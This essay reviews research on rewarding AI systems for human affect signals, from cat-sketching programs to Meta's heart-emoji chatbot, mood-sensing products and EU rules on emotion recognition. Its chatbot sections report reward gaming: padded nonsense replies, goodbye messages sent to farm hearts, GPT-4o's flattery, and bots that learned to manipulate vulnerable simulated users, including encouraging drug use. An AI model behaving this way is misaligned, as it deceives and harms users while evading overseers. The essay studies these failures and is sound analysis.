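Researchers have trained AI systems on smiles, pulse signals, cheerful replies and heart emojis. Most of these systems had little power over the people whose reactions they learned from, since they drew cats or steered a simulated car. They are therefore better evidence of what an AI can learn from such signs than of what it might do to people to get better readings. Chatbots are the main exception, because what they write directly affects how users reply.

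### Learning from faces

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used people's facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches of cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. Visitors to a website looked at sketches while software scored their expressions through a webcam. In a pilot, ratings of a sketch's quality correlated positively with how amused people looked (0.55) and negatively with how hard they seemed to be concentrating (−0.58). The team then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained the program to draw sketches that it predicted would get more amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration.

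The retrained program drew cats with larger, smiling faces. New viewers looked more amused and less sad than viewers of the original program's sketches, though nobody asked the viewers about their mood. In a separate comparison, people preferred the new sketches 2,843 times to 1,770. The researchers wanted better drawings, and the drawings improved along with the viewers' expressions.

People's expressions were also sometimes misleading. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws or at their own image on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. People looked sadder as they saw more sketches, so a program that could choose its audience might have raised its score just by finding new visitors. Jaques and colleagues suggested that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests, much as Hibbard had hoped. A sketching program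 can't test that, because it can influence people's expressions only by showing them drawings.

In a method called TAMER, a person trains a program by pressing keys to reward or punish what it does. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of the method at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a character in a Mario game while cameras filmed their faces. Only the keypresses trained the character. Afterwards, the researchers used the faces of 498 people to build software that guessed from two seconds of video whether someone had pressed a key to reward or to punish.

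The guesses were right 66 percent of the time for people who had no reason to think their faces mattered, and 78 percent of the time for people who believed their faces would help train the character and were also competing with others. The researchers then reran the training in simulation with the guesses in place of the keypresses. For the competitive group that knew about the faces, the character scored about 10, compared with about 20 when the guesses were perfect. For the other groups, it did little better than with random feedback.

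People who thought their facial expressions counted exaggerated them, which probably made the guesses easier. They were then smiling less as a sign of how they felt than as a way to give instructions. That works for teaching Mario to jump, but it would spoil a mood score, since people would be showing the camera what they wanted the machine to do.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded the reactions of seventeen people watching a simulated bus pick up passengers and crash into roadblocks and parked cars. They told participants only that they were recording reactions for research. The participants' pay depended on the bus's earnings, so the researchers could assume that pickups pleased them and crashes didn't. A neural network learned to infer from face and head movements which of the three events had just happened.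 When six of the researchers tried to rank the events by watching the faces, only one did clearly better than chance.

Ten new people then watched a bus that used their reactions to work out what each object was worth and steered accordingly. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a bus driving at random.

Unlike the optimizer in the earlier argument, this program treated a pleased face as evidence of what the person wanted, and then pursued that. Once it had inferred that passengers were valuable, telling a joke or flashing a reminder to smile would not have helped it, because its goal was not to produce smiles. The fourth premise, that reward depends on the marker alone, therefore did not hold. But the researchers had to list in advance what a reaction could be about, which is easy when there are only three kinds of object but very hard for a person's life.

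Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a robot is learning from their faces might fake reactions to manipulate it, and that companies might record reactions without consent to make advertising more persuasive. Neither their experiment nor the one in Amsterdam measured whether anyone felt better.

A robot tutor described by Li and colleagues comes closer to a happiness optimizer. In 2016, Gordon and colleagues put it in preschool classrooms with 34 children for two months. They rewarded it when software classified a child's facial expression as pleased and engaged, and it learned to adapt its encouragement to each child. The robot could influence the expressions that earned it rewards, though only by talking and moving.

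### A car that avoids stress

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, rewarded a simulated car for keeping its driver calm, although it had no driver. They first asked four people to drive through a maze on a screen with a pulse sensor on one finger. Stress makes the blood vessels in the fingers narrow, so the pulse wave gets smaller. A neural network learned to predict the size of the wave, from 0 to 1, from the view through the windscreen. The self-driving car then earned

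reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

where the task reward could be speed, for example, and λ is the weight on the task.

Suppose a parked car scores 0 for speed and 0.9 for calm, and a moving car scores 0.8 for speed and 0.7 for calm. (These numbers are invented.) If λ, the weight on speed, is 0.25 and calm gets the remaining 0.75, moving earns 0.725 and parking 0.675, so the car drives. If λ is 0.1, moving earns 0.71 and parking 0.81, so the car stays parked.

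With λ at about 0.25, McDuff and Kapoor's car learned faster and went longer without crashing than a car rewarded only for the task. With a very low λ, it stayed safe by barely moving, much as an AI that minimized Ana's cortisol would keep her away from job interviews.

All four drivers said the task was at least a little stressful, but they rated it only once, so nobody knows whether their pulse followed their stress from one corner to the next. The car could not raise its reward by changing someone's body, because the reward came from a prediction about the road. This may be a good use for a marker, since the car learned from the pulse readings that tight corners are dangerous, and nobody's happiness depended on the score.

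In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a reward model on spontaneous smiles. A simulated vehicle that learned using this model explored more of its surroundings and collided less, without anyone having to smile during the vehicle's training.

### Chatbots rewarded for cheerful replies

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on how people had replied to earlier ones. The reward went up when users wrote more positive words, typed more, kept the conversation going or laughed (measured by counting each "ha"). It also went up when the bot's reply was close in meaning to the user's message or the bot asked a question.

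Bots trained only to maximize reward exploited the reward for asking questions, which they could earn without any help from the user. They asked a question at every turn and made each reply as long as the software allowed, filling most of the space with nonsense. The researchers prevented this by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grew as a bot's choice of words moved away from ordinary conversation. Bots trained with the penalty wrote intelligible sentences and became noticeably polite and cheerful.

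Ninety online workers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, such as fluency and empathy. Among bots trained on a single signal, the one rewarded for positive sentiment had the highest total, 15.4 out of 35, compared with 13.0 for one trained on users' up and down votes. The margins of error were about 1.5 points, so the true gap may be small.

The reward-trained bots got more positive reactions from users than the model they started from, but no better ratings for quality. Perhaps people reply warmly to a warm bot out of politeness, even when the conversation is poor. The chats may still have cheered people up, but the workers rated the bot, not their own mood. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same general approach, in which people chat freely and software computes rewards from implicit signs of satisfaction.

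### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The best-documented case of gaming comes from Meta's commercial chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of the chatbot to earn heart emojis, which users can attach to messages they like. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the company first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. It then trained the chatbot on three rewards at once, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested different weights for the hearts reward with real users.

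| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28 percent increase is small in absolute terms, about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Most of the visible change was in tone, which became bubblier, with more exclamation marks.

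The chatbot learned to say goodbye because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The chatbot could write the goodbye without first providing the pleasant conversation. In one example, a highly scored reply to a user's greeting said how nice it had been to chat. The version with the most weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

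Before this training, the reward model had looked excellent because its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation was weak evidence of what would happen when one was. The first premise of the earlier argument has the same weakness.

Han and colleagues limited the gaming by keeping the weight on hearts low. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repetitive goodbyes, although the word was already almost three times as common as before. They suggest it would be better to reward hearts only when a reply also scores high for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where the user might expect one.

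The experiment clearly shows gaming, but not harm to anyone's wellbeing. The fall in helpfulness was measured by another model's score, and Meta did not ask users how they felt after a conversation or a month later. This omission matters because hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which may attract people who are lonely. For example, when a user said they were having a bad day, the reward model preferred a reply that listed sources of help over one that ended by asking what was on their mind. Some users would be better off with the list, but others would have wanted to talk.

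### Chatbots trained for approval

A thumbs-up signals approval more than mood, but training on it raises the same problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days. It said several changes had together caused the flattery, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This plausibly hurt some people, but the company reported no measurement of users' wellbeing.

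Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Some of these users responded well to manipulation, and one chatbot learned to encourage a simulated recovering addict to take drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users were easy to manipulate, chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it does.

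Developers have also rewarded chatbots for a simulated person's feelings. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model simulated the user and scored its own simulated emotional state after every reply, and that score was the chatbot's reward. The trained chatbot did far better on a test of emotional support, but a language model also simulated the user in that test, so at best the chatbot has learned what another model predicts a comforted person would say.

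The closest evidence of harm to real people comes from a study of flattery rather than of training. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a personal conflict with either a flattering chatbot or a more neutral one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better. A chatbot trained on such ratings would learn to flatter. The researchers measured people's intentions, not how they felt in the following weeks, but losing a friend over an argument would make most people's lives worse.

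### Products that sense mood and respond

Most products that sense mood use a marker as information, the way a nurse might look at a chart before talking to a patient, and don't optimize the mood itself.

UbiMyTherapist, a prototype from the University of Ottawa, estimates a user's emotional state from heart-rate variability, tone of voice or text. *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, the thesis behind it, describes how a language model writes replies using this estimate, the user's history and a collection of psychological knowledge. In *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, the university reports that volunteers and licensed therapists rated the system above ordinary chatbots, especially for empathy and personalization. Popa (2026), in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*,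 reports that the study had 24 participants.

The university says UbiMyTherapist's main advantage is that it can offer help before the user asks, but the team is still planning live help triggered by a smartwatch. As described, the system chooses its words partly based on the user's signs of emotion and is not rewarded for improving them. The published ratings cover the quality of its replies, so whether it makes people feel better is unknown.

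In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) did measure how people felt. For four weeks, 30 adults talked every other day to a chatbot that received sleep, activity and heart rate data from a ring they wore. Another 30 talked to a chatbot that remembered only earlier conversations. Both chatbots suggested exercises from dialectical behavior therapy, and neither received a reward for changing the ring's readings.

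Average stress, on a scale from 0 to 40, fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The difference in how fast stress fell was not statistically significant, and because the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, something other than the ring data may have caused it. People also rated how pleasant their mood was before and after each chat. Their ratings rose by about 0.5 points out of 9 with the ring chatbot and 0.8 with the other, again with no significant difference. Participants found the ring chatbot more personal and praised its personalization three times as often.

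One conversation shows why a chatbot should ask before it interprets. A participant felt bad about a few unproductive days, and the chatbot said it made sense that they felt fragile, because their activity was up and their recovery was down. The participant explained that they had spent the energy traveling with their partner. Shimgekar and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to prioritize the person's own account over the data when the two differed. An AI rewarded for raising the recovery score would have had a reason to advise against the trip.

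EmBot, another prototype, starts a supportive conversation when a wearable device detects stress. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), several experts who tried it said that the chatbot should explain what it had detected, such as a faster heart rate. Users could then tell it if there was another cause, such as climbing stairs. It is doubtful whether timing conversations this way helps. In a four-week workplace study that Shimgekar and colleagues cite, people completed more exercises when sensors triggered the prompts than when the prompts followed a schedule, but their stress did not fall significantly more.

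A small change could turn any of these products into an optimizer. If a company trained the next version on the replies that were followed by a slower heart rate, a slower heart rate would become a target, even though the app would look the same to users.

### Mood monitoring at work

Employers have gone further than app developers in asking people to change a marker. In 2019, call center workers at the insurer MetLife were using software from Cogito that monitored their calls. It showed them a coffee cup if they sounded tired and a heart if they needed to sound more caring. Managers could see how they did. The software coached workers in surface acting, though it did not choose its prompts to maximize a happiness score.

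The Japanese company Hitachi used AI to try to make workers happier. It developed name tags that recorded body movement and software that estimated a group's happiness from the pattern. In 2016 it began a trial with about 600 of its sales staff, in which an AI analyzed the data and advised each person on how to spend their time, such as when to meet certain colleagues. The AI was trying to raise the same movement-based estimate that was used to measure happiness. Good advice of this kind could improve a working day, but Hitachi had validated the measure by comparing whole groups' movements with their questionnaire answers, which doesn't establish that changing one person's movements makes that person happier.

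### The European ban on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act prohibits the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and remains in force at the end of 2026. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law's preamble gives reasons much like Barrett's for doubting such systems.

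The law makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the European Commission interprets them narrowly in its 2025 guidelines. An employer can't justify general stress monitoring or burnout detection by calling it a health measure. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the law, so companies can still use systems that detect when a pilot or driver is sleepy.

The ban largely doesn't cover text. The law defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, heartbeats and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of what someone types. An employer who scores the mood of the team chat therefore doesn't break this rule, though data protection law may still forbid it. In Koch and colleagues' recordings, words revealed far more about mood than tone of voice did, so the ban leaves out one of the more informative markers.

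The law distinguishes between detecting that someone is smiling and inferring that she is happy, and counts only the inference as emotion recognition. A camera that only counted Ana's smiles might therefore be legal under this rule, even if an AI were rewarded for the count.

The guidelines also allow a call center to analyze its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees' voices. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. Since August 2, 2026, organizations that use it have had to inform the people it analyzes that it is being used. The stricter duties for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect on the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

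These rules restrict inferring emotions, whether or not an AI then tries to change them. A robot tutor like Gordon's would probably be illegal in a European preschool today. The ban doesn't cover a companion chatbot trained on heart emojis, because the chatbot uses no biometric data. Another part of the law, which prohibits manipulative AI, could apply to such a chatbot, but regulators would have to show that the manipulation had caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. That would be difficult if the developer had counted heart emojis but never asked users how they felt.
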